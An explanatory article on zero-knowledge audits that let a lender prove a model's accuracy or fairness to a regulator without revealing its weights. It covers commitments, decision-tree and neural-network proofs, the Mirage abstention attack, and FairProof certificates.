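# Zero-knowledge audits of model accuracy and fairness without revealing weights

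## What a confidential audit has to prove

In a zero-knowledge audit, the owner of a machine-learning model proves to an outside auditor that the model reached a stated level of accuracy or fairness on a test, without revealing the model. The owner is mainly keeping secret the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and determine every output. The cryptography behind these audits dates from the 1980s. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews its use in machine learning from 2017 onward.

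Lending is a natural use for confidential audits. A lender trains a model on past loans and uses it to decide who gets credit. The model is worth money partly because competitors do not have it, so the lender treats it as a trade secret. But a regulator has to know whether the model predicts repayment well and whether it disadvantages groups such as women or Black applicants. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) describes growing distrust among consumers, who are subject to decisions by models that nobody outside the company can inspect.

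The US lending platform Upstart uses non-traditional data in its model, including data on borrowers' higher education. In 2020, two advocacy groups raised concerns that this could lead to discriminatory lending. Upstart and the groups agreed to appoint a civil rights law firm, Relman Colfax, as independent monitor. The firm's third report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), found approval disparities for Black applicants large enough to justify a search for a fairer model. The parties received a confidential version of the report, and the public version omitted the commercially sensitive parts.

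### Scores, weights and queries

Publishing a score of 92% accuracy wouldn't prove that the lender's model is that accurate. The lender may have computed the score on unusually easy data or with a different model.

A model's owner could give the auditor its weights, which would be by far the best outcome for the auditor. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Bucknall and Chan (2024) point out that auditors with access to a model's inner workings can run stronger attacks on it, interpret it more thoroughly and fine-tune it (train it a little further to see what changes). But sharing the weights is risky for the owner. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) warns that overly broad access can undermine a company's competitive advantage or let bad actors exploit the system's vulnerabilities.

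In Europe, trade secrecy is not an absolute defence against disclosure. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the EU's Court of Justice, a mobile operator had refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit score. The scoring company argued that trade secrecy excused it from explaining the score any further. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought the company owed her, among other things, the mathematical formula. The Court of Justice decided that a company in this position must disclose the claimed secret to a court or supervisory authority for assessment, as Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025) explains. The case concerned one person's right to an explanation, not a general audit, but it suggests that an authority can obtain a formula if it insists.

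Negotiated access can also work, though in this case it took a special agreement for a single lender, Upstart. Upstart's monitor published four reports in about three years. Protect Borrowers' *LDF, SBPC, and Upstart Announce Final Monitorship Report* (2024) records that Upstart adopted nearly all of the recommendations but disagreed with a key one about a fairer alternative model.

The remaining option is to let the auditor submit test applications and read the results. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats such query access as the minimum an auditor should have, because the results are faithful to how the system behaves in practice. This seems too generous, since the results are faithful only if the same model processes both the auditor's applications and those of real customers, and the auditor cannot check that through an interface the lender runs. Weights on a disk raise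 the same doubt, because they could be a copy made for the audit.

### Commitments

What the regulator needs first is a way to pin the lender to one model. A commitment does this: it is a short string that fixes a piece of data without revealing it. The lender takes its weights $w$, draws a long random number $r$, and publishes

$$c = \mathrm{Commit}(w; r).$$

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simple construction that runs $w$ and $r$ together through a hash function, a standard routine that reduces a file of any length to a short fingerprint. Opening the commitment means revealing $w$ and $r$. Anyone who has them can recompute the fingerprint and compare it with the original.

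A commitment has to be hiding, meaning that $c$ leaks nothing about $w$. In the formal test, an adversary picks two models, receives a commitment to one of them, and has to guess which. The scheme is hiding if the adversary does at most negligibly better than a coin flip. Hiding requires the random number, since without it the adversary could hash both models and see which hash matched $c$.

A commitment also has to be binding, meaning that the lender cannot find a second model that opens the same $c$. For a hash commitment, such models exist because there are far more possible models than possible values of $c$, but finding one is computationally infeasible.

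### Zero-knowledge proofs

A commitment alone is of little use to the regulator, who would have to see $w$ to test it. The second tool, a zero-knowledge proof, removes that need. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, defined it as a proof that conveys nothing except that the claim is correct. One of their examples shows how such a proof is possible.

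A prover wants to convince a verifier that a number $y$ is not a square modulo $x$, meaning that no whole number has a square that leaves remainder $y$ when divided by $x$. For large $x$, nobody knows a fast way to check this without extra information such as the factors of $x$. So the verifier picks a random $z$ that shares no factor with $x$ and secretly flips a coin. It sends $z^2$ modulo $x$ on heads and $z^2y$ modulo $x$ on tails, and the prover has to say which side came up. If $y$ is not a square, the heads message is always a square and the tails message never is, so a prover who can tell squares from non-squares always answers correctly. If $y$ is a square, the two kinds of message look exactly alike and the prover can only guess. The chance that a lying prover guesses right 20 times in a row is $2^{-20}$, about one in a million. An honest verifier ends up convinced but learns nothing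 else, because the prover's correct answers only repeat coin flips the verifier already knew.

The example shows the three properties that every proof in an audit must have:

- Completeness: if the claim is true and both sides follow the protocol, the verifier accepts.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no cheating prover gets the verifier to accept, except with negligible probability.
- Zero knowledge: whatever the verifier sees during the exchange, it could have produced by itself, knowing only that the claim is true.

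The third requirement can fail if the verifier is dishonest. In the example given by Goldwasser and colleagues, a dishonest verifier could send 42 instead of a proper message and learn from the reply whether 42 is a square, so they built a more elaborate version to prevent this. In an audit, the regulator could be the dishonest verifier. Luck and colleagues assume that the auditor is curious but follows the rules, and note that a stronger proof system would protect the model from an auditor who doesn't.

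Audits also need knowledge soundness, a stricter kind of soundness that requires the prover to actually hold the secret evidence, called the witness. NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of proving that a number $N$ is a valid key by proving knowledge of two secret primes whose product is $N$. Knowledge soundness is essential for a hash commitment because so many models would in principle open the same $c$ that the claim "some passing model opens $c$" is almost certainly true, so proving it is useless. The lender has to show that it holds such a model, and because the commitment is binding, it will not find a second model that opens $c$. A regulator who wants to require such proofs cannot yet cite a finished NIST standard, because NIST is still collecting candidate schemes. It received previews of some in 2026.

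### The audit statement

With both tools in hand, the lender can make the claim on which all zero-knowledge audits of this kind are built:

> I know weights $w$ that open commitment $c$, and metric$(w, S)$ meets threshold $t$.

Here $S$ is the audit set, the test data on which the two sides have agreed to measure the model, and the metric is any formula they choose. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson showed, under a common assumption, that every claim whose evidence a computer can check quickly has a zero-knowledge proof, as Goldwasser and colleagues report. The audit statement is such a claim, since anyone with the weights could run the model on $S$ and compute the metric. To make the proof, the lender's software rewrites the whole computation, including the metric, as arithmetic on integers modulo a large prime. Checking the proof usually takes much less computation than producing it, according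 to Peng and colleagues.

*ZkAudit*, described in the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), extends the template by having the owner commit to the training data as well as the weights. Auditors can then request the result of any function of the two. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) applies the template to language models and replaces the threshold with a claimed value $v$. Soundness then means that the owner cannot substitute other weights, change the declared architecture, or claim a value that the committed weights do not attain on $S$.

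An audit can prove either that a metric meets a threshold or that it has a particular value. Proving a threshold leaks less, because the auditor learns only whether the model passed, not its score. Zero knowledge cannot hide information that follows from the statement being proved.

### Accuracy and fairness as formulas

Suppose the audit set holds ten past applicants, five from group A and five from group B. All of them received loans, so the lender knows who repaid. The model's decision on applicant $x$ is $f_w(x)$, with 1 for approve and 0 for refuse, and the outcome is $y$, with 1 for repaid.

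| Applicant | Group | Repaid ($y$) | Model's decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | A | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | A | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | A | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | B | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | B | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | B | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | B | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | B | 0 | 0 |

The error rate is the share of applicants whom the model gets wrong:

$$\mathrm{err}(w,S) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\mathbb{1}[f_w(x)\neq y].$$

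The model errs on applicants 4 and 8, so the error rate is 2/10 = 0.2 and the accuracy is 80%.

The demographic parity gap is the difference between the two groups' approval rates:

$$\mathrm{gap}(w,S) = \left|\frac{1}{n_A}\sum_{x\in S_A} f_w(x) - \frac{1}{n_B}\sum_{x\in S_B} f_w(x)\right|.$$

The model approves four of five applicants in group A and two of five in group B, so the gap in approval rates is |0.8 − 0.4| = 0.4. It is equally accurate for both groups, with one error in five each, but in group A it approves someone who defaulted, while in group B it rejects someone who repaid.

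This formula subtracts one rate from the other, whereas Relman Colfax divides them and treats a ratio below 0.90 as a disparity large enough to matter. The ratio here is 0.5. The choice of measure matters when approvals are rare. If a lender approves 2% of one group and 1% of the other, the difference is only 0.01, but the ratio is again 0.5.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, think demographic parity is the wrong target altogether. A lender can satisfy it by picking good borrowers in one group and careless picks in the other, so long as the percentages match. It can also condemn a perfect model. Had four people in group A repaid and only two in group B, a model that made no mistakes at all would show a gap of 0.4. They propose equalized odds, which compares people with the same outcome:

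$$\Pr[f_w(x)=1 \mid A, y] = \Pr[f_w(x)=1 \mid B, y] \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1.$$

The model in the table fails both conditions. Among those who repaid, it approves 3/3 in group A but 2/3 in group B. Among those who defaulted, it approves 1/2 in group A but none in group B.

All of these measures depend only on decisions, outcomes and group membership. Hardt and colleagues call such measures oblivious and prove that no oblivious test can distinguish between certain situations that people might judge quite differently. Computing the measure inside a zero-knowledge proof leaves this limitation in place.

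Individual fairness compares people directly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, require that similar people receive similar treatment:

$$D(M(x), M(x')) \leq d(x, x').$$

Here $d$ measures how different two applicants are for the purpose of this decision, $M(x)$ gives the probabilities of approval and refusal for applicant $x$, and $D$ measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. If $d$ assigns distance zero to two applicants who differ only in sex, the model must treat them identically. The table contains no measure of similarity, so it cannot show whether the model meets this condition. Dwork and colleagues concede that finding a defensible $d$ is among the hardest parts of their proposal, and suggest that a regulator might impose one or a civil rights organisation might propose one.

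Now let the regulator demand an error rate of at most 0.25 and a parity gap of at most 0.1. The lender can prove the first and cannot prove the second. The information divides as follows:

- Public, in the sense that both sides have it: the ten applicants' records with their groups and outcomes, the commitment $c$, the type and size of the model, the two formulas, the thresholds and the verdict.
- Secret: the weights $w$, the random number $r$, every intermediate result, and the last column of the table.

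The last column stays secret only because the thresholds are loose. If the lender proved an error rate of zero, the auditor could infer all ten decisions from the outcomes it already has.

### One dataset, one set of weights

The regulator does not much care about these ten people, whose loans are over. It cares about the population they came from: everyone who might apply. Luck and colleagues separate the two with a second formula. If $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution from which applicants come, the true error rate is

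$$\mathrm{err}(w) = \Pr_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}[f_w(x)\neq y],$$

and the proof establishes only $\mathrm{err}(w,S)$. Soundness, as they point out, concerns a fixed statement, and $S$ is part of the statement. With ten applicants, swapping one person for another can move the measured error by 0.1. A larger sample narrows the uncertainty, provided the lender did not build its model around the sample in the first place.

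The proof likewise covers only the weights that open $c$, and the lender may now be running a different model. A customer can guard against this by requesting a proof of inference, which shows that the committed model produced this decision from this customer's data. Without such proofs, the auditor must trust the lender that the certified model is the one in use.

Models in use change, often for ordinary reasons. Relman Colfax found an alternative to Upstart's model that would likely have been viable and less discriminatory, but Upstart updated the model before the analysis was complete, so Relman Colfax could only recommend repeating the analysis on the new version. A zero-knowledge certificate for the old model would also have stopped applying after the update, since the new weights do not match the old commitment.

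## Proving accuracy on a test set, from decision trees to neural networks

Of the models a lender might use, a decision tree is the easiest to audit in zero knowledge. It puts each applicant through a series of comparisons, such as whether income is below 30,000. Each answer determines the next comparison, until the applicant reaches a leaf marked approve or refuse. Luck and colleagues count decision trees among the most popular models for loan approval and fraud detection, so auditing them is useful in practice.

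*Zero Knowledge Proofs for Decision Tree Predictions and Accuracy* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2020) shows how the owner of a secret decision tree can prove its accuracy on a public dataset, starting with a proof of a single prediction.

### One applicant's path through the tree

The lender could commit to its tree by hashing the whole thing as one file, but then a proof about one applicant would have to process every node. Zhang and colleagues hash the tree node by node instead, from the leaves upwards. The hash of a leaf covers its decision, and the hash of any other node $v$ covers its comparison and the hashes of the two nodes below it:

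$$h_v = H(\text{attribute}_v,\ \text{threshold}_v,\ h_{\text{left}},\ h_{\text{right}}).$$

The commitment $c$ is the hash of the top node, or root, combined with a random number. If the lender later alters a single threshold, every hash above it changes, and so does the commitment.

Suppose an applicant earns 42,000 and owes 8,000. The root compares income with 30,000 and sends the applicant right. The next node compares debt with 20,000 and sends the applicant left, to a leaf marked approve. To prove this decision, the lender gives the proof the nodes on the applicant's path and the hash of each branch not taken. These are enough to recompute the root's hash and check that it matches $c$. The proof doesn't use the rest of the tree, so the work grows with the tree's depth.

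The lender must also show that each comparison came out as claimed. Arithmetic modulo a prime has no "less than", because numbers that fall below zero wrap around to the top. So the lender subtracts the threshold from the applicant's value and proves that the difference fits into, say, 32 binary digits. Here, an income of 42,000 minus the threshold of 30,000 gives 12,000, which fits. With an income of 25,000, the difference would wrap around to a number close to the prime, which is far too long to fit.

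Finally, the proof has to use the applicant's real income and debt while hiding which attributes the tree looked at. The obvious method searches the whole record at every level, which takes about $d \times h$ steps for $d$ attributes and $h$ levels. Zhang and colleagues have the lender rearrange the record so that the attributes come in the order in which the tree uses them. The lender then proves that the rearranged record $b$ has the same entries as the original record $a$. Each entry is a number that encodes both the attribute and its value, and the check is

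$$\prod_i (z - a_i) = \prod_i (z - b_i)$$

at a random $z$ that the lender cannot predict when it fixes $b$. If the entries differ, the two sides are different polynomials and agree at very few points, so a random $z$ almost certainly exposes the lender. In the simplest case, where no attribute appears twice on the path, the work falls to about $d + h$ steps.

### Five thousand predictions and a count

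To prove accuracy on the whole audit set, Zhang and colleagues hash the entire tree once instead of repeating the hashing for every record, because hashing inside the proof takes a lot of computation. With 5,000 records and a tree 23 levels deep, the lender might otherwise have to hash more than 100,000 nodes. Most of those hashes would be repeats, since the largest tree in the experiments has only 1,029 nodes. A product check like the one above then shows that every node on every path comes from the hashed tree.

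Counting the correct decisions is easy by comparison. For each record, the proof compares the tree's decision with the label and produces a 1 if they match and a 0 if they don't. It adds these up and releases only the total, so the auditor learns the accuracy but generally not which records the tree got right.

For the tree with 1,029 nodes, tested on 5,000 samples with 54 attributes each, the proof took 250 seconds to generate, or about a twentieth of a second per sample. It was about 287 kilobytes long and took 15.8 seconds to verify. The proof lets the owner keep the tree secret, but it saves the auditor no work, since an auditor who had the tree could classify the same samples in a fraction of a second. Cryptographers have since found faster proofs for trees and extended them to forests, which combine the outputs of many trees.

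### Neural networks

Each prediction from a decision tree 23 levels deep uses only a small part of the tree. A neural network normally uses all of its weights on every input, so proving its accuracy takes much more computation per test item.

*zkCNN* (Liu, Xie and Zhang, 2021) covers convolutional networks, which recognise images by sliding small grids of weights across them and adding up the products at each position. Its proofs use the sumcheck protocol, a way of checking a very long sum without redoing it. The verifier sends random numbers one at a time, and each one reduces the claim to a simpler one, until the verifier need only check the value of a polynomial at a single random point. A false total passes only with negligible probability. In the paper's version for convolutions, the extra work of proving grows more slowly than the work of computing the convolution.

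Liu and colleagues tested their scheme on VGG16, an image classifier with 16 layers and 15 million parameters. Proving one prediction took 88.3 seconds, which was 1,264 times faster than earlier schemes. The proof was 341 kilobytes long and took 59.3 milliseconds to verify. But they proved accuracy on at most 20 images, which is too few to show much about a classifier.

How little follows from a standard bound, Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose the auditor draws $N$ test items at random and wants at most a 5% chance that the measured accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by more than $\epsilon$. Then it needs

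$$N = \frac{\ln 20}{2\epsilon^2}.$$

With 20 images, $\epsilon$ is about 27 percentage points, so a model that got 18 of them right could have a true accuracy of 70%.

Kang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, used this inequality to estimate the cost of an audit. Estimating accuracy to within 5 percentage points takes 600 images, which cost them $99.93 in cloud computing. Estimating it to within 1 point takes 14,979 images and costs $2,494.90. (The paper prints the formula with $N$ in the wrong place, but these sample sizes are right.) The prices are for a small version of MobileNet v2, a network built to run on phones. The cost rises with the square of the precision, which is why the 1-point audit costs 25 times as much as the 5-point audit.

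Kang and colleagues were the first to produce such proofs for networks that classify ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Earlier systems could handle only small images such as handwritten digits. Their most accurate network had the right label among its top five guesses 79.2% of the time. Proving one of its predictions took about 41 minutes, and checking the 5,952-byte proof took about 10 seconds. The smallest network needed under three minutes per proof, but its top-five accuracy was only 59.1%. A later revision of *Scaling up Trustless DNN Inference with Zero-Knowledge Proofs* cuts the proving time from 41 minutes to about 14 and the cost of the 600-image audit to $63.71.

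Kang and colleagues measured the proving times without a commitment to the weights, which an audit needs. Hashing the weights inside the proof takes about as long as proving the prediction, so proving times for an audit should be about twice as long. The dollar figures already include the commitment.

Neural networks normally compute with decimal fractions, which take a lot of computation to imitate in a proof's arithmetic modulo a prime. Kang and colleagues instead use a version of the network with weights rounded to 8-bit integers. For steps that are not simple sums and products, they prepare a table of all possible inputs and outputs, and the owner proves that each pair it used appears in the table. This works well, with a slight loss of accuracy. However, the proved score applies to the rounded network, and the owner may be serving the original.

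Proving has become much faster since. Qu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *VerfCNN, Optimal Complexity zkSNARK for Convolutional Neural Networks*, prove a VGG-16 prediction in 12.6 seconds, about ten times as long as it takes to run the network on an ordinary processor. At that speed, one machine could finish a 600-image audit in just over two hours. For image classifiers of this size, proving time is no longer a good reason to refuse an audit, though language models are far larger and need their own methods.

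### From a certificate to the served model

In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) focus more on what happens after the test than on speed. They worry about a "Volkswagen scenario", named after the carmaker whose diesel engines polluted less in emissions tests than on the road. In this scenario, a vendor fine-tunes a model for safety, which somewhat reduces its performance, reports the safety results, and then serves the version without the fine-tuning.

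To create an attestation that customers can use later, the model's owner runs it on a benchmark, proves each prediction, and publishes the proofs with the result and a hash of the weights. A customer who doubts an output can then challenge the owner to produce a proof of inference for that output with the same hash.

The software behind this, a toolkit called ezkl, accepts almost any model in a common file format. South and colleagues tried it on eight, from linear regression to a small language model:

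| Model | Parameters | Time to prove one output | Time to verify |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple neural network for handwritten digits | 3,600 | 0.3 s | 0.02 s |
| Small convolutional network | 19,800 | 3.1 s | 0.03 s |
| Decoder that generates images of faces | 1,065,000 | 142 s | 0.42 s |
| nanoGPT, a small language model | 250,000 | 2,781 s | 2.69 s |

The language model has a quarter of the face decoder's parameters but takes almost 20 times as long to prove, because proving time depends on the number of operations and a language model reuses its parameters many times. The proof for a single token, which is a word or part of a word, takes 2,781 seconds, or about 46 minutes. Memory is an even tighter limit, since the owner needs a 219-gigabyte file to make this proof.

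An owner can present the results in two main ways. It can publish all the individual proofs, which lets anyone see the model's output on every test item. A competitor could train a copycat model on those outputs, but outsiders could also analyze them in ways the owner never intended. South and colleagues give the example of facial recognition, where a good overall score can hide much worse accuracy for people who are not white men. Alternatively, the owner can add a further proof that combines the results and reveals only the score. This protects the owner better but prevents outsiders from doing that analysis. A regulator that accepts only the score should therefore decide beforehand which subgroups it wants scores for.

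A challenge shows only that the owner has the certified model and that this model yields the disputed output, not that the owner ran it at the time. If a lender secretly used a cheaper model that agreed with the certified one on 97 applicants out of 100, it would pass 97 challenges out of 100. This seems tolerable for those 97 applicants, who got the decision the certified model would have given. But the three wrong decisions matter to the regulator, and they are found only if someone challenges them.

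Random sampling solves this at modest cost. Kang and colleagues calculate that if 366 randomly chosen predictions all pass verification, the customer can be 95% confident that the owner has tampered with no more than 1% of predictions. This check cost about $61 in 2022, and the sample doesn't have to grow with the number of predictions served. The owner must not know in advance which predictions the customer will pick. The customer can therefore choose them after they have been served, provided that both sides have kept a record of the inputs and outputs that neither can alter.

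Rounding weakens the check a little. If the owner serves the original network but proves claims about the rounded one, the two can give slightly different outputs for the same input, so South and colleagues accept outputs that match within set accuracy bounds. For an applicant near the cut-off, a slight difference can turn an approval into a refusal. Requiring the owner to serve the rounded model would be cleaner.

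### Letting the auditor choose the question

In all these systems, the owner proves a claim about a finished model, but not about how it was trained. ZkAudit, the system in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (2024), also covers training. The owner commits to the data and weights and proves that honest training on that data produced those weights. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the training examples, and an owner who controlled that order could steer the result. ZkAudit therefore uses a public source of timestamped random bits.

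The auditor sends its question, a function $F(\text{data}, \text{weights})$, only after that. The proof of the answer hashes the weights again to show that they are the ones from the training stage. The auditor learns only the answer and the model's architecture.

This lets the auditor check much more than a fixed accuracy test does. $F$ could be accuracy on the auditor's own test set. It could also count how many of the audit records appear in the training data. That count would expose a lender that had trained on the test, which no proof about the weights alone can do.

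ZkAudit does not verify the quality of the training data. A lender could falsify its loan records before hashing them, and the proof would still be accepted. The amount of computation is another obstacle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes training as orders of magnitude more complex than inference, because it runs for a long time and each step depends on the ones before. Proofs of training have therefore started with simpler models. *ZKBoost* (2026) extends them to XGBoost, a popular method that builds many decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. That may be the more useful advance for lenders, who work with tables of applicant data rather than photographs.

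### Accurate models that abstain

Even an honest accuracy score can miss a kind of discrimination. Many models in sensitive uses are allowed to abstain and leave the decision to a human when the highest probability they give to any answer is too low. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) describes how a dishonest lender could abuse this. The lender marks unwanted applicants as uncertain instead of refusing them, then puts them through long reviews and demands for more paperwork until they give up, so the regulator sees few refusals.

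To show that this is practical, Rabanser and colleagues built an attack called Mirage. The lender picks a region of applicants, for instance everyone in a certain occupation. Outside the region, the model trains normally. Inside it, training pushes the model towards these probabilities, where $C$ is the number of possible answers and $\varepsilon$ is a small number of the lender's choosing:

$$\text{correct answer: } \varepsilon + \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}, \qquad \text{each other answer: } \frac{1-\varepsilon}{C}.$$

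With two answers and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.55 and the wrong one 0.45. The correct answer is still more likely, so accuracy hardly drops. But if the lender manually reviews every case where the higher probability is below 0.8, it will review everyone in the region.

An accuracy proof would not detect this tampering, because it counts correct answers without measuring the model's confidence. A proof of inference would not detect it either, because the model really does compute a confidence of 0.55. Rabanser and colleagues also prove that an owner can always alter a standard neural network's confidence inside a chosen region without changing it elsewhere. A proof of honest training might rule out such tampering, but they considered those proofs infeasible for all but simple models.

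They propose to prove calibration instead. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are correct. Mirage makes a model underconfident, and this shows up as a mismatch. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts the $n$ predictions into bins by confidence and averages the mismatch:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|.$$

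Here $n_b$ is the number of predictions in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}_b$ is the share of them that are correct, and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ is their average confidence. In Confidential Guardian, the owner proves in zero knowledge that this error stays below a public threshold on a reference dataset from the auditor.

Suppose the auditor's dataset has 1,000 applicants, 100 of them in the targeted region. The model's predictions for these 100 have 55% confidence, but 95 are correct, and the model is perfectly calibrated on everyone else. The calibration error is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04. If only 10 of the 1,000 come from the region, the error drops to 0.004, and the model would probably pass. So the method works only if the reference data covers the targeted people well, and the auditor needs some idea of who they might be. Failing the test doesn't prove bad intent, because models built in good faith are often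 badly calibrated too.

### Who supplies the audit set

How much an auditor can conclude from any of these proofs depends on where the audit set came from and when the owner first saw it, and the systems make quite different assumptions about this. *pvCNN* (Weng, Weng and colleagues, 2022) goes furthest in keeping the data from the owner. It combines proofs with encryption that allows computation on encrypted data, so several testers can contribute private test data.

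| System | Who supplies the audit set and labels | What the owner sees |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nobody in particular: the dataset is public | Everything, possibly before committing |
| Liu and colleagues | Nobody in particular: the dataset is public | Everything, possibly before committing |
| Weng and colleagues | Several outside testers | The testers' data stays private |
| Kang and colleagues | The customer | Everything, but only after committing |
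| South and colleagues | Usually the owner, who picks a public benchmark | Everything, before committing |
| *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* | The auditor, as part of its question | The question, but only after committing |
| Rabanser and colleagues | The auditor | At least the inputs, since it runs the model on them |

An owner who knows the audit set before committing can fit the model to the answers. South and colleagues concede that such a model would pass every check, including later challenges.

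Kang and colleagues avoid this by having the owner commit first. But in their protocol, once the customer hands over the test data, the owner can work out its own score and withdraw before proving anything. A sensible owner with a bad model would always do so, and then look for a customer with an easier test. To discourage this, the protocol requires a large deposit for every model, so that an owner can't cheaply return under a new name, and customers can turn away owners who withdraw too often. A regulator can more simply treat a withdrawal as a fail.

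None of these systems checks the labels. This hardly matters for photographs, since anyone can check a label by looking at the picture. For loans, the label records whether the borrower repaid, and the lender is usually the one who knows. If the regulator gets its outcomes from the lender, the lender can raise the score by relabelling a few defaults as repayments, and the proof will still be valid. The regulator could take repayment records from a credit bureau instead, but it would still have no outcomes for people nobody lent to, whom a lending audit most needs to know about.

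## Fairness certificates computed from the weights: FairProof and FairZK

Two systems avoid this problem by computing fairness from the model's weights instead of a labelled test set, so they need no repayment records. FairProof, built by Yadav and colleagues, gives each customer a fairness certificate for the decision made about them. *FAIRZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that computes an upper bound on the difference between two groups' average scores, using the weights and some summary statistics about the applicants.

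### Distance to the nearest boundary

FairProof certifies individual fairness and measures similarity by the straight-line distance between two applicants' records, leaving out sensitive attributes such as sex. A model $f$ is $\epsilon$-individually fair for an applicant $x^*$ if, for every possible applicant $x$,

$$\lVert x_{\setminus S} - x^*_{\setminus S} \rVert_2 \leq \epsilon \implies f(x) = f(x^*),$$

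where $x_{\setminus S}$ is the record without the sensitive attributes. The certificate is a radius $\epsilon$ for which this holds. In the experiments, the features are standardised, so the radius is in standard deviations.

FairProof works on networks built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, and zero otherwise, so for any applicant each unit is either on or off. As long as no unit switches, the network is one linear formula. The network therefore divides the space of possible applicants into regions with flat sides, one region for each pattern of on and off units. Crossing a side into the next region switches one unit. Inside a region, the boundary between approval and refusal is also flat, because it lies where two linear formulas are equal.

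Take a network with a single hidden unit, where $u$ is income and $v$ is debt (both standardised), and $s$ is 1 for women and 0 for men:

$$h = \max(0,\ 3u - 4v - 2s), \qquad \text{approve if } h > 1.$$

Where the unit is off, $h$ is zero and the network refuses everyone. Where it is on, the decision boundary is the line $3u - 4v - 2s = 1$. The distance from a point to this line is the difference between the two sides of the equation, divided by the length of the vector of coefficients on $u$ and $v$, which is $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. For an applicant with $u = 2$ and $v = 0$, the distance is (6 − 1)/5 = 1 for a man and (6 − 2 − 1)/5 = 0.6 for a woman. The certificate has to hold for both, so the radius is the smaller distance, 0.6.

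A network with ten hidden units can have up to 1,024 regions, and the number can double with each additional unit. FairProof avoids checking them all by using an existing search algorithm, GeoCert. The search starts in the applicant's region, lists the distance to each of its sides, and takes the nearest side on the list. If that side lies on the decision boundary, the search ends and its distance is the radius. If not, the search crosses into the neighbouring region, adds that region's sides to the list, and again takes the nearest. FairProof repeats the search for every value of the sensitive attribute and reports the smallest radius.

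### What the lender proves and what the customer gets

GeoCert normally calculates the exact distance to each side by solving an optimisation problem, which would be very slow to prove. Yadav and colleagues instead use the distance to the infinite plane containing the side, which takes only simple arithmetic. The plane is never farther away than the side, so this substitution cannot make the reported radius too large.

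The lender runs the search outside the proof and then proves five things about it:

- The first region contains the applicant and follows from the committed weights.
- The distances are correct.
- Each new region really is a neighbour, meaning that it differs in one unit and shares the side that the search crossed.
- The last side lies on the decision boundary, and the earlier ones do not.
- The search always took the nearest side left on the list.

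The certificate ends with two short proofs, one that the lender reported the smallest of the radii and one that the decision came from the committed network. The proof omits regions that the search never entered. But before serving anyone, the lender must compute, once, a reference point in every region and on each of its sides for use in later proofs. The number of these points grows exponentially with the number of hidden units.

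The customer receives the decision, the radius and the proof, and checks the proof against the public commitment. The customer also learns how many sides the search examined for each value of the sensitive attribute, which Yadav and colleagues acknowledge is a leak.

The published algorithm appears to omit a necessary check. It measures the distance to the boundary separately for men and for women, but never compares the two decisions. In the example network, an applicant with $u = 0.8$ and $v = 0$ has $h = 2.4$ as a man and gets the loan, but has $h = 0.4$ as a woman and does not. The distances are 0.28 and 0.12, so the algorithm would certify a radius of 0.12 even though the applicant's sex alone determines the outcome. The lender can fix this with little extra computation by proving the decision for each value of the sensitive attribute and showing that the decisions all match.

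### Results on small networks

Yadav and colleagues tested FairProof on three public datasets. Adult is used to predict income and Default Credit to predict loan defaults, both with sex as the sensitive attribute. German Credit contains loan applications, with foreign-worker status as the sensitive attribute. The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of two to eight units. The figures are averages over 100 applicants, measured on one processor without parallel computing.

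| Dataset and hidden layers | One-time proving | Proving per customer | Verification | Proof size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| German Credit, 2 and 4 units | 0.67 min | 1.17 min | 0.8 s | 43 KB |
| German Credit, 4 and 2 units | 3.61 min | 4.90 min | 4.6 s | 98 KB |
| Default Credit, 2 and 4 units | 1.11 min | 2.08 min | 2.1 s | 52 KB |
| Default Credit, 4 and 2 units | 2.31 min | 3.52 min | 3.2 s | 76 KB |
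| Adult, 4 and 2 units | 1.72 min | 3.94 min | 4.1 s | 100 KB |
| Adult, 8 and 2 units | 1.34 min | 3.94 min | 3.0 s | 181 KB |

Proving time depends mostly on how many sides the search examines, which averaged between 13 and 41. The slowest part is checking whether a side lies on the decision boundary, because the search does this at every step. A few minutes per customer is acceptable for a mortgage, but these networks are far smaller than anything a lender would use. Yadav and colleagues concede that FairProof may not be practical for very large models.

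Yadav and colleagues also tested whether the radius separates fair models from unfair ones. Earlier research had found that regularisation, which keeps weights small during training, makes models fairer, so they trained some networks with it and some without. In the version of the paper published in 2024, they report average radii between 8.4 and 20.3 for the regularised networks and between 0.25 and 0.65 for the others.

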